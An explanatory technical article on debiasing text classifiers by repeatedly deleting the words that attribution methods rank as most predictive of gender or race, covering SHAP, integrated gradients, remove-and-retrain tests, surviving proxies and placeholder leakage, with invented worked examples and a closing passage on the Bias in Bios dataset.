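# Iterative removal of the most predictive words as a debiasing method, and the proxies it can leave behind

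## How the deletion loop works and why proxies can survive it

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories. It might label a résumé "call back" or "reject", or an online comment "toxic" or "acceptable". It learns from examples that people have already labelled, and it reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Many of these decisions should not depend on a protected attribute such as gender or race. But the words of a text often reveal that attribute, and a classifier can learn to detect it without anyone intending it to.

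One remedy is to change the text before it reaches the classifier. Scrubbing deletes a fixed list of explicit indicators, such as names and pronouns, in one pass. The deletion loop also targets proxies, which are words or patterns that correlate with the protected attribute without naming it, such as a sport or a student society. A developer ranks the tokens by how much they contribute to a model's output, deletes the highest-ranked, and repeats. How much information about the attribute survives depends on which words occur together in the data and on what the ranking measures. Both effects are easier to see in small invented examples than in a corpus of real documents.

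### Fairness through unawareness

The loop descends from an older idea, fairness through unawareness, which holds that a decision procedure cannot discriminate on a protected attribute it never receives. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this "fairness through blindness" and describes how it fails. Other data can predict the missing attribute so well that a test on them is, in practice, a test on the attribute, which the paper calls redundant encoding. For example, deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a social-network profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because the preferences of his male friends help to predict his own. The paper adds that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised it as one. This makes it hard to write a complete list of words to remove.

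Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, rejected unawareness for the same reason, crediting the point to work from 2008. Outside text, the standard example of a proxy is the postal code. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, point out that segregation ties postal codes to race, so an algorithm without access to race can still infer it. They do not reject blinding, though, and cite a text-processing program that became fairer, with no loss of overall performance, when its developers masked names and pronouns during training. They conclude that people must test a blinded algorithm where it operates rather than presume it is free of bias.

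The deletion loop is a natural reply to the objection. If other words encode the attribute, find those words and delete them too.

### The loop step by step

In its general form the procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect texts together with a record of each person's protected attribute.
2. Train a classifier on the texts.
3. Apply an attribution method, a procedure that scores how much each token contributed to the model's output, and combine the scores into one ranking for the whole collection.
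4. Delete the top *k* tokens wherever they occur, or mask them with a placeholder.
5. Measure how well a model can still predict the attribute from what remains.
6. Stop if the result is low enough, or if the text has become useless for its purpose. Otherwise go back to step 3 with the same model, or to step 2 to train a new one.

Masking keeps the remaining words in their original positions, which helps models that depend on word order. But if the masked words were more common in women's texts, the number of placeholders becomes a cue to gender.

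The classifier in step 2 can predict either the protected attribute or the actual decision, so the loop has two versions. In the attribute version, the developer trains a model to predict the protected attribute and deletes the words it relies on most. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) used this version to remove up to 40,000 gender-predictive features from résumés. In the decision version, the developer deletes the group-revealing words that drive the output of the model making the decision. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier projects of this kind, which used attribution scores to find predictive sensitive features and removed them before training.

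The attribute and decision versions of the loop remove different words. An attribute model gives a high rank to any word that separates the groups, even if it has no influence on the decision, so some deletions remove text without changing any decisions. A decision model gives a high rank to words that matter for the task, and someone must still judge which are proxies and which are qualifications. The decision version also leaves in every proxy that the current decision model doesn't use, and the next model trained on the same text may use it.

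### Three ways of ranking words

The oldest ranking comes from logistic regression, a model that adds up one weight per word. If *x*ᵢ is 1 when word *i* occurs in a text and 0 when it does not, and *p* is the predicted probability that the subject is a woman, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A word with a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of "woman", and one with a weight of −0.7 roughly halves them. The method ranks words by the absolute value of their weights.

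Neural networks have no single weight per word, so they need something more general. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the words and the winnings are the model's output. Write *v(S)* for the output one would expect knowing only the words in the set *S*. The score of word *i* among *n* words is

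φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over every set S that leaves out word i

The bracket on the right is the change in output when word *i* is added to the words in *S*. The factorials average that change over every order in which the words can be added. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once *v* is fixed, this is the only additive scoring that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of sets doubles with each extra word, so software relies on samples and simplifying assumptions. For a linear model with independent features, the sum reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its difference from its average.

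Integrated gradients take a different route. A gradient measures how much the output moves when one nudges an input slightly. It can be zero for an important word if the output has already levelled off, much as one more lamp makes no difference in a bright room. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this by starting from a neutral baseline *x′*, which for text can be a vector of zeros in place of the words, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input *x*:

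IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline. The method needs 20 to 300 calls to the network, while exact Shapley values need an enormous number.

SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley rule splits it evenly. The researchers think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, but a deletion loop would start from a different list depending on which method it used.

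Both methods also score a token within one text, whereas the loop needs a single list for the whole collection. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, for instance, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) averaged SHAP values across letters and considered only tokens that occurred at least 20 times. Averaging signed scores can miss a word that points to women in one context and to men in another, because its average can be near zero.

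Attribution methods vary widely in how well they track bias. Wang and colleagues compared 14 variants on hate-speech detection, testing whether identity words tended to score highly when replacing them with another group's words changed the prediction. Occlusion, which removes a token and records the change in output, did well, as did gradient methods that summarise a token's score by its magnitude. Variants that averaged the signed components did considerably worse. None of the methods was reliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

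The most important limitation for the loop is that all three rankings describe only what one trained model uses. A word with zero weight in a logistic regression ranks last, even if it is strongly associated with gender. Sundararajan and colleagues adopt an axiom that requires a score of zero for any variable the model's function does not depend on. This property is surely right for explaining a model but wrong for finding all the information about gender in a text, as two invented cases show.

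### Two words that always occur together

Suppose half the résumés in a collection come from women and half from men, every woman's résumé contains both "ballet" and "recital", and no man's contains either. A model trained to predict gender from these résumés has a weight of 4 on "ballet", a weight of 0 on "recital", and an intercept of −2. It classifies every résumé correctly, since each woman's résumé scores 2 and each man's scores −2.

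By the linear SHAP formula, "ballet" has a SHAP value of 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 in a woman's résumé and −2 in a man's. "Recital" has a value of 0 in both. The loop deletes "ballet". The model now gives every résumé the same score of −2 and predicts "man" each time, so its accuracy is 50%, which is chance. All remaining SHAP values are zero, so a loop that keeps the same model has nothing left to delete and appears to have succeeded completely.

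Then somebody trains a new model on the edited résumés. The weight moves to "recital", and accuracy returns to 100%. Every applicant's gender can still be predicted from the text because the deletion removed only the word that the previous model used.

How likely a model is to put all the weight on one of two twin words depends on the training method. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the weights, tends to pick out a few features from a correlated group. The elastic net, which also penalises the squared weights, spreads weight across the group. If the two words in the example had weights of 2 and 2, they would rank equally and the loop would delete both.

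The credit "recital" receives also depends on which version of SHAP one computes, because the formula does not define what it means to know only some of the words. Interventional SHAP treats the unknown words as independent of the known ones, and gives "recital" zero. Observational (or conditional) SHAP keeps the dependence between them, so knowing that "recital" occurs lets one infer "ballet", and hence the model's output. The two words then share the credit equally, getting 1 each in a woman's résumé.

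Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the health-survey records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no importance, but observational values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use. The researchers suggest that observational values could help detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded.

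Using observational values in the loop has two drawbacks. Computing them requires a good estimate of how every set of words predicts every other, which is hard in general and harder for language than for a handful of health measurements. They also do worse on the usual test of a deletion run, which is how quickly the model's output changes. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues set loan applicants' features to the average one at a time, in order of their attributions, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That ranking is true to the model, so following it is the quickest way to change the model's output, and it therefore scores well when the same model is used for scoring.

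According to the taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), specialists disagree about the default. Some recommend interventional values for nearly all uses, while others object that calculating them involves running the model on combinations of features that never occur. Here, a résumé with "recital" but without "ballet" would be such a combination.

When two words carry nearly the same information about the attribute, training a new model in every round is a more practical repair. After the first word is deleted, the second round finds its twin, "recital", and deletes that too. Recursive masking with retraining works this way and requires one training run per round. It helps much less when information about the attribute is spread across many words.

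### Many weak cues

Suppose another collection, again half women, has 101 words of interest, each occurring in 60% of women's texts and 40% of men's. Within each gender, the words occur independently of one another. Guessing "woman" if a given word is present and "man" if it is absent is right only 60% of the time, so each word alone reveals little about gender. But a model can make this guess for every word and choose the majority answer, which is more accurate because independent errors tend to cancel.

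| Words in the vote | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |

Read from the bottom up, the table shows how accuracy falls as the loop deletes words. No word is noticeably more predictive than the others, so any ranking is arbitrary, and removing half the vocabulary lowers accuracy by about five points. Lowering accuracy to 68% requires deleting 96 of the 101 words, along with any useful content they carry.

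The textbook chapter *Classification* makes the same argument with browsing histories. When the chapter was written, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States. The correlation was too small to classify anyone by, but combining many such sites makes classification feasible. The chapter concludes that in large feature spaces the sensitive attribute is generally redundant given the other features. Unlike the invented words, real words come in clusters. Someone who writes "ballet" is more likely to write "recital", so the second word adds little to the vote. Accuracy therefore climbs more slowly in real text than in the table, though a real vocabulary also has tens of thousands of words to draw on.

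The example also shows how a deletion run can seem to remove more information than it does. Suppose the original model counts how many of the 101 words occur in a text and classifies the writer as a woman if the count is 51 or more. After the loop deletes 50 words, a text must contain all 51 remaining words to reach the threshold, and practically none does. The model then classifies practically everyone as a man, and its accuracy drops to 50%. A new model, with its threshold reset to 26 out of 51, is right 93% of the time. The old model's counts still contain the information too, since they are higher for women's texts than for men's, but its threshold is now too high.

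### Three questions about a deletion run

"Did it work?" can mean at least three things here, and each has its own test.

- Did the original model lose the attribute? The fixed-model test runs the original, unchanged model on the text after deletion.
- Can a newly trained model recover it? The retrained test trains a new model on the text after deletion and measures what it can predict. The result is the residual predictability of the attribute.
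- Did decisions about the groups become more equal? This needs the decision model and its outcomes, compared group by group.

The first two require a measure of how well a model predicts gender or race, and plain accuracy is a poor one when the groups differ in size. In the recommendation letters that Alexander and colleagues studied, 69% of the applicants were men, so a program that always answers "man" would be right 69% of the time without using any information from the letters. The accuracy reached by always guessing the larger group is called the majority baseline, and any report of a model's accuracy needs to include it.

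Macro F1 also corrects for group size, by averaging the groups' F1 scores with equal weight. A group's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of texts assigned to the group that belong there, and recall is the share of the group's texts that the model assigned to it. The program that always answers "man" has an F1 of 0.82 for men and 0 for women, so its macro F1 is 0.41. Tossing a fair coin for each letter gives about 0.48. Since no single macro F1 value means "chance", a score needs to be compared with a baseline from the same data.

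AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example of the 101 words, the original model's accuracy fell to 50% after 50 deletions, but its AUROC would still be about 0.98, so it matters which of the two a fixed-model test reports.

A common measure of bias in decisions is the true positive rate gap, the difference between two groups in how often a system recognises positive cases. If a screening program calls back 80% of the qualified men and 70% of the qualified women, the gap is ten points. Hardt and colleagues proposed a gap of zero as a fairness standard called equal opportunity. Demographic parity, a simpler standard, requires only that the program accept both groups at the same rate, whether or not the applicants are qualified.

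The ballet example passes the fixed-model test perfectly but fails the retrained test completely, so passing one test does not guarantee passing another. Chance-level accuracy on the retrained test is much stronger evidence, but it covers only the kind of model that was trained. The same problem arises when researchers erase concepts from the numerical representations inside language models. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that a non-linear classifier can still retrieve an attribute that has been hidden from every linear one. Removal also protects only the attribute that the developer measured. In an advertising example from Dwork and colleagues, an advertiser who treats people with and without HIV equally can still single out those who have AIDS.

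Being able to predict gender from a résumé does not imply that decisions are unequal. A résumé may reveal the applicant's gender through a dozen words to which the screening model gives no weight. The retrained test then correctly detects a leak, but the leak affects no decisions. This is a reason to treat residual predictability as a measure of what a future model could use, and to look for harm in the decisions themselves.

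If the text contained no trace of the attribute, any classifier that used only the text would accept both groups at the same rate, but its true positive rates could still differ. Suppose the texts don't reveal whether an applicant is a man or a woman, half of each group is qualified, and half of each group's texts read as strong. Among men, the qualified applicants are exactly those with strong texts. Among women, the strength of the text is unrelated to qualification, perhaps because their referees write carelessly. A classifier that accepts everyone with a strong text accepts half of each group, but it accepts 100% of the qualified men and 50% of the qualified women.

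Inequality can also enter through the outcome that the model learns to predict, and deleting parts of the input won't remove it. Hertwig and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm that selected patients for intensive care programmes without data on race. It used past health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Because unequal access to care had meant less spending on Black patients, they received lower risk scores than equally sick White patients.

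Wang and colleagues found on real data that a model can become less sensitive to racial terms while its errors become more uneven across racial groups. One of their models, a version of the language model BERT, labelled comments as toxic or not. When they trained it on extra copies of the comments with racial terms swapped, their index of its sensitivity to such swaps fell from 3.17 to 0.50. But the disparity between racial groups in false positives rose from 0.50 to 5.88, and the disparity in false negatives rose from 10.04 to 18.45. No method they tried improved every measure for every kind of bias.

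### What complete removal costs

When the protected attribute is correlated with the correct label, removing every trace of it makes perfect accuracy impossible. Hardt and colleagues make this objection to demographic parity, using loans as an example. If default rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor of who will repay.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if predictions are independent of the group, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the data have a positive label. A classifier whose predictions are independent of gender gives a positive answer to the same share *r* of each group. Its error rate is at least the distance between *r*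 and 0.6 among men, and at least the distance between *r* and 0.4 among women. These distances add up to at least 0.2 for any *r*. So however the text is edited, any such classifier has an error rate of 10% or more for at least one group.

The bound disappears when the label is unrelated to the attribute. It also doesn't predict how much accuracy a given deletion run will lose. A classifier that errs on 15% of each group has a sum of 0.3, above the floor of 0.2, so in principle it could lose the attribute without becoming less accurate. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, found something similar with tabular data. Across several datasets, models trained without the protected attribute were almost as accurate as models trained with it and had smaller gaps between the groups in the rate of positive decisions.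 Their explanation is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so one can often choose a more equal model without losing much accuracy. However, they removed only one column of a table and left the proxies in, which is a far milder operation than deleting thousands of words.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives the corresponding limit in terms of information. Perfect erasure means that the altered data reveal nothing about the attribute. Such data can retain at most the information that the original would give someone who already knows the attribute. The unavoidable loss therefore equals the information that the original carried about the attribute, which is at most one bit for an attribute with two values. That is very little compared with the content of a résumé, but only an ideal transformation loses so little. Word deletion is far from ideal,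 since deleting "ballet" also removes the fact that the applicant danced. Most of the information lost in a long deletion run is probably lost because deleting words is imprecise, rather than because perfect erasure requires it.

Accuracy measures agreement with the labels in the data, so whether a drop in accuracy is a real loss depends on what those labels record. In hiring, they often record what recruiters decided rather than who would have done the job well. Parasurama and Sedoc observe that a screening model trained on a biased recruiter's decisions will learn to use proxies for gender that have nothing to do with the job. If the model stops using them, it will agree less often with that recruiter, and its measured accuracy will fall.

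## A controlled test: masking important words and retraining

Researchers also use deletion to test attribution methods. If a method has found the words that matter to a classifier, removing them should reduce the classifier's performance more than removing the same number of random words. The classifiers in these experiments predict things like the sentiment of a film review or whether a patient has diabetes, not a protected attribute. But predicting gender from a résumé is the same kind of task with a different label, so much of what the experiments show about redundant words also applies when the loop removes words that predict a protected attribute.

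### Why a fixed model misjudges edited text

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, which removes the least important word rather than the most important, recomputes the importance scores, and repeats for as long as the model's answer stays the same. A word's importance is the model's confidence with the word minus its confidence without it, which they approximated with gradients. One would expect the remaining words to justify the answer.

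The shortened inputs were mostly nonsense. One reading-comprehension model received a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", but the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions in that dataset averaged 2.3 words. People struggled to answer them, and their F1 score fell from 81 to 32. When Feng and colleagues showed people these questions next to randomly shortened ones, preferences split almost evenly.

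They attribute this to neural networks being overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data. The model had not been trained on one-word questions, so its confidence on them means very little. The word rankings were also unstable. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single other word was deleted. A ranking computed once can therefore be out of date after the first deletion.

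Here the model kept its answer after the information was gone. The opposite error, in which a model fails while the information is still there, is worse for debiasing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network classified 76.68% of the original images correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with an average colour. A new network trained on the damaged images classified 63.53% correctly, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the first network, not from missing information.

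Masking can itself disturb a model's output. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), models fine-tuned on ordinary text scored below the majority-class baseline when every token was masked. A model with no information about the input should match that baseline, so the lower score means that the masks themselves were disturbing the output. Training on partly masked text removed the problem. A gender classifier that fails on masked text without retraining may likewise be failing because it cannot process the masks.

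### ROAR and the problem of redundancy

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the features of every training and test example, replaces the top-ranked share with an uninformative value, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. The faster the new model's accuracy falls as the share grows, the better the ranking. The researchers compared 18 attribution methods and two controls on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting.

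Integrated gradients and the other basic methods all seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining they did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often worse. Two variants did far better than random. Both combine many noisy estimates, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

Retraining changed the result on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The researchers deliberately removed the 12 useless features first. The fixed model's accuracy still fell quickly, which made a terrible ranking of feature importance look good. The retrained model's accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

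Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR's results can be ambiguous. If accuracy drops, the removed features were informative. If it doesn't, either the ranking was bad or the remaining features carry the same information, as "recital" did once "ballet" was gone. This ambiguity is a nuisance when testing an attribution method, since a good method may get no credit. It doesn't matter when the goal is to remove gender, because unchanged accuracy means the deletion failed in either case.

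How much redundant information survives also depends on which features are removed together. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the area of bird photographs without using any information about the model. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle, presumably because scattered pixels leave similar-looking neighbours behind. They also found that blurring an attribution map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. They conclude that a good score does not by itself show that an attribution method describes the model well.

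That objection matters less in debiasing, which aims to remove information rather than describe a model. The rectangle result suggests deleting clusters of related words together. But Song and colleagues tested only images, and text may behave differently.

### Recursive ROAR

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) introduced Recursive ROAR, a version of ROAR adapted to text and changed to deal with redundancy.

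1. Train a model on the original texts.
2. Score every token in every text with an attribution method.
3. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text.
4. Train a new model on the masked training texts and record its performance on the masked test texts.
5. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, mask a further 10% while keeping the old masks, and go back to step 4 until nothing is left.

Ordinary ROAR uses the first model's ranking throughout instead of rescoring, so it may not remove a twin like "recital" until late. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the ranking, Recursive ROAR matched the best possible order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

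The main experiment used eight datasets. Two contain film reviews labelled by sentiment (SST and IMDB), and two contain hospital records, averaging more than 2,000 tokens, labelled for diabetes or for the type of anaemia. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The last three, from the bAbI collection, are artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts to answer.

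Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model. BiLSTM-attention is a small recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and computes a weight, called attention, for each token. RoBERTa-base is a larger pretrained language model, which in this experiment processed at most the first 512 tokens of a text. They compared four ways of ranking tokens by importance: attention (for the BiLSTM only), the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. As a control, they masked the same share of tokens at random. They repeated everything with five random seeds because training twice on the same data can give somewhat different models.

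To summarise each curve they compute a relative area. Write *b(r)* for the performance after masking a share *r* of tokens at random, *p(r)* for the performance after masking the top-ranked share, and *b(1)* for the performance when everything is masked. Then

score = ∫ ( b(r) − p(r) ) dr / ∫ ( b(r) − b(1) ) dr

A ranking no better than chance scores 0, one worse than chance scores below 0, and one that brought performance straight to the floor would score 100%. The averages over five seeds, in per cent, were:

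| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: input × gradient | BiLSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
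| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No ranking performs best on every dataset and model. Integrated gradients come first on film reviews with both models, but on SNLI they do worse than chance with the BiLSTM and best with RoBERTa. Some of the averages are also uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for RoBERTa with integrated gradients on diabetes runs from about 1 to 38. A developer therefore has to try several rankings for a deletion loop on the actual data and model, rather than choose one by reputation.

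On the diabetes records, the gradient ranking looked no better than random masking for either model under ordinary ROAR, but with rescoring, under Recursive ROAR, it scored 57.4% and 57.9%. The ranking had been reasonable in the ordinary test too, but long hospital records repeat information, and the repetitions had kept performance up after masking.

Masking tokens one at a time, and training a new model after each, lowered performance more than masking a larger batch at once. With integrated gradients on the diabetes dataset, RoBERTa still had a macro F1 of 65% after 10% of each record (about 51 tokens) was masked at once, but 55% after 10 tokens were masked one by one. The floor for that dataset is 45%. On bAbI-3 with the gradient ranking, accuracy was 65% after about 30 tokens were masked at once and 30% after 10 were masked one by one. A batch of top-ranked words probably includes several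 that the current model uses weakly, while the best substitutes for the strongest word don't rank highly until that word is masked. Masking one token at a time requires a training run per token, and Madsen and colleagues judged that SHAP needed too much computation to use in the procedure at all.

The floor needs checking because it can be well above the majority baseline. On SNLI, RoBERTa still reached 71% accuracy after every token in one of the two sentences was masked, against a majority baseline of 34%, because the other sentence predicts the label quite well by itself. A loop that edits the body of a job application but not the list of referees could have the same problem.

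### Information in the gaps

Placeholders can also reveal gender. If the loop masks "ballet" in the earlier collection, where only women's résumés contain the word, the placeholder will also appear only in women's résumés. A retrained model can then identify gender with 100% accuracy, even after "recital" is deleted.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak in images. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method selects the pixels of the object, and after their removal the hole is on the left or the right. Writing *C* for the class, *M* for the pattern of removed features, *x′* for the edited input and *I* for mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), they split what is left as follows:

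I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is what the edited input reveals about the class to someone who already knows the pattern. The second is what the pattern reveals by itself. The third is what the pattern would add for someone who already has the edited input. When the gaps are plainly visible, the third term is zero, and everything the pattern reveals about the class remains in the edited input.

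The positions of the removed pixels can reveal a lot about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for photographs in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Their fix is to fill each gap with a slightly noisy average of the surrounding pixels, so that a network can't easily tell where the gaps are. In text, the nearest equivalent is to replace each removed word with an ordinary one, drawn in the same way for everyone.

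Masking words cannot increase the information a text carries about the attribute, as long as the edited text depends only on the original text and perhaps some unrelated randomness. This is the data processing inequality, I(A; X′) ≤ I(A; X), where *A* is the attribute, *X* the original text and *X′* the edited one. Masking a fixed list of words meets the condition if the developer applies the same list to every text, even though building the list required gender labels.

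A rule that uses a model's prediction to choose which words to mask in each text also satisfies this condition, but it may make the information easier to extract. According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), a network trained to select features can encode its predicted class in which feature it leaves visible, so that the feature's value no longer matters. A simple model that could not have inferred gender from the full text might then infer it from which words are masked.

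The guarantee fails when the rule uses the true label. Suppose "warm" occurs in 60% of women's recommendation letters and 40% of men's, and there are as many women as men. An editor removes it from the women's letters only. Now any letter with "warm" must be about a man, and the best possible accuracy from this one word rises from 60% to 70%.

| Edit | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Delete "warm" from every letter | 50% |
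| Delete "warm" from women's letters only | 70% |
| Mask "warm" in women's letters only | 80% |

Masking does worst because a placeholder identifies a woman and the surviving word identifies a man. Only the letters with neither leave any doubt.

Madsen and colleagues point out, with a similar example, that Recursive ROAR has this flaw. Their attribution scores explain the correct label of each text, so the choice of tokens to mask depends on that label and can leak it. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at around 60% masking, which could not happen if masking only removed information and the model had already been using all of it. Rescoring helps somewhat, because the next round can mask a word that has come to reveal the label. They argue that the leak can make a ranking look worse than it is but not better. In a debiasing loop, the same leak would make the text look more revealing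 than it would after a uniform deletion, and if the developer released the edited texts, they really would be more revealing.

### Deletion tests on newer language models

Most recent deletion tests on language models leave the model fixed because retraining takes a lot of compute, so they still have the unfamiliar-input problem. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much this problem matters, using seven open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They kept the top-ranked 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced it with words from other texts. They counted how often the top-ranked tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size.

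Whether a ranking beat random selection often depended on how the words were removed. For Llama 3.2 on a version of SNLI, the attention ranking beat random sets of words 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. Across all the English deletion tests, 18 of 56 rankings lost to random selection more often than they won. Most of these were gradient rankings that gave high scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Mask symbols produced even worse results. For GPT-2 on film reviews, the attention ranking's win rate fell from 59.8% under deletion to about 13% with mask symbols, since these symbols don't normally appear in the training data of models that generate text word by word. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two methods of removal and always comparing with random sets.

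Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different fault in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. An attribution method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words, and may do well for that reason alone. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Comparisons between deletion loops need a similar control, because deleting 100 common words removes far more text than deleting 100 rare ones.

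A large language model may also answer without using the text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such models may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word is removed, and they therefore consider deletion tests unreliable. Likewise, an unchanged prediction of gender doesn't prove that the text still reveals gender, because the model may predict "man" for every engineer. Accuracy above the majority baseline, on people the model has no prior knowledge of, is much better evidence.

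*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tested attribution methods with and without retraining and found the same order both times, so testing without retraining does not always mislead. But even an accurate test on a fixed model can favour a ranking that works poorly for debiasing. In a masking experiment in *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients caused large drops in accuracy on hate speech by picking out a few explicit toxic words, but missed the implicit words around them. A method with the same weakness would be a poor way to remove gender cues, because it would find "she" but miss proxies such as "ballet".

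### What a debiasing loop has to do

An informative removal loop trains a new model after each round and uses it to rank the remaining words. It deletes only a few words at a time, at least near the end, when a single word may account for most of the remaining predictive power. It applies the same word list to every text and does not use a person's true attribute to decide how to edit their text. It also tests how well the attribute can still be predicted for people whose texts were not used to build the list. It repeats this test over several training runs, because a two-point drop in one run could be due to the random seed.

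If the masked words are replaced with placeholders, the developer also needs to check whether the placeholders' positions predict gender. They can do this by blanking out all the real words and training a model on the positions alone. If the model predicts gender, deleting the masked words outright or filling the gaps may help, although the length of the text can still be a cue.

Randomly deleting the same amount of text is a useful control, but a debiasing loop has to do more than beat it. A ranking passes an attribution test if performance falls faster than it does under random masking, while debiasing succeeds only if performance falls to the level of a model with no text. The gradient ranking on the diabetes records easily beat random masking, but that result alone is not enough to determine how many words must be removed before a new model can no longer detect diabetes.

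## Online biographies: from deleting pronouns to repeated deletion

Much of the research on removing gender from text uses one collection of professional biographies, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They collected the biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 1,406 of rappers to 118,400 of professors. The median length is 72 tokens. People usually write these biographies in the third person, so the pronouns indicate the subject's gender, which the dataset records only as male or female.

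The opening sentence of each biography states the person's occupation, and a classifier has to predict that occupation from the rest of the text. The task stands in for automated recruiting, where a program sorts people by the text of their web pages. If such a program misclassifies a female surgeon, she may never hear about a surgical post.

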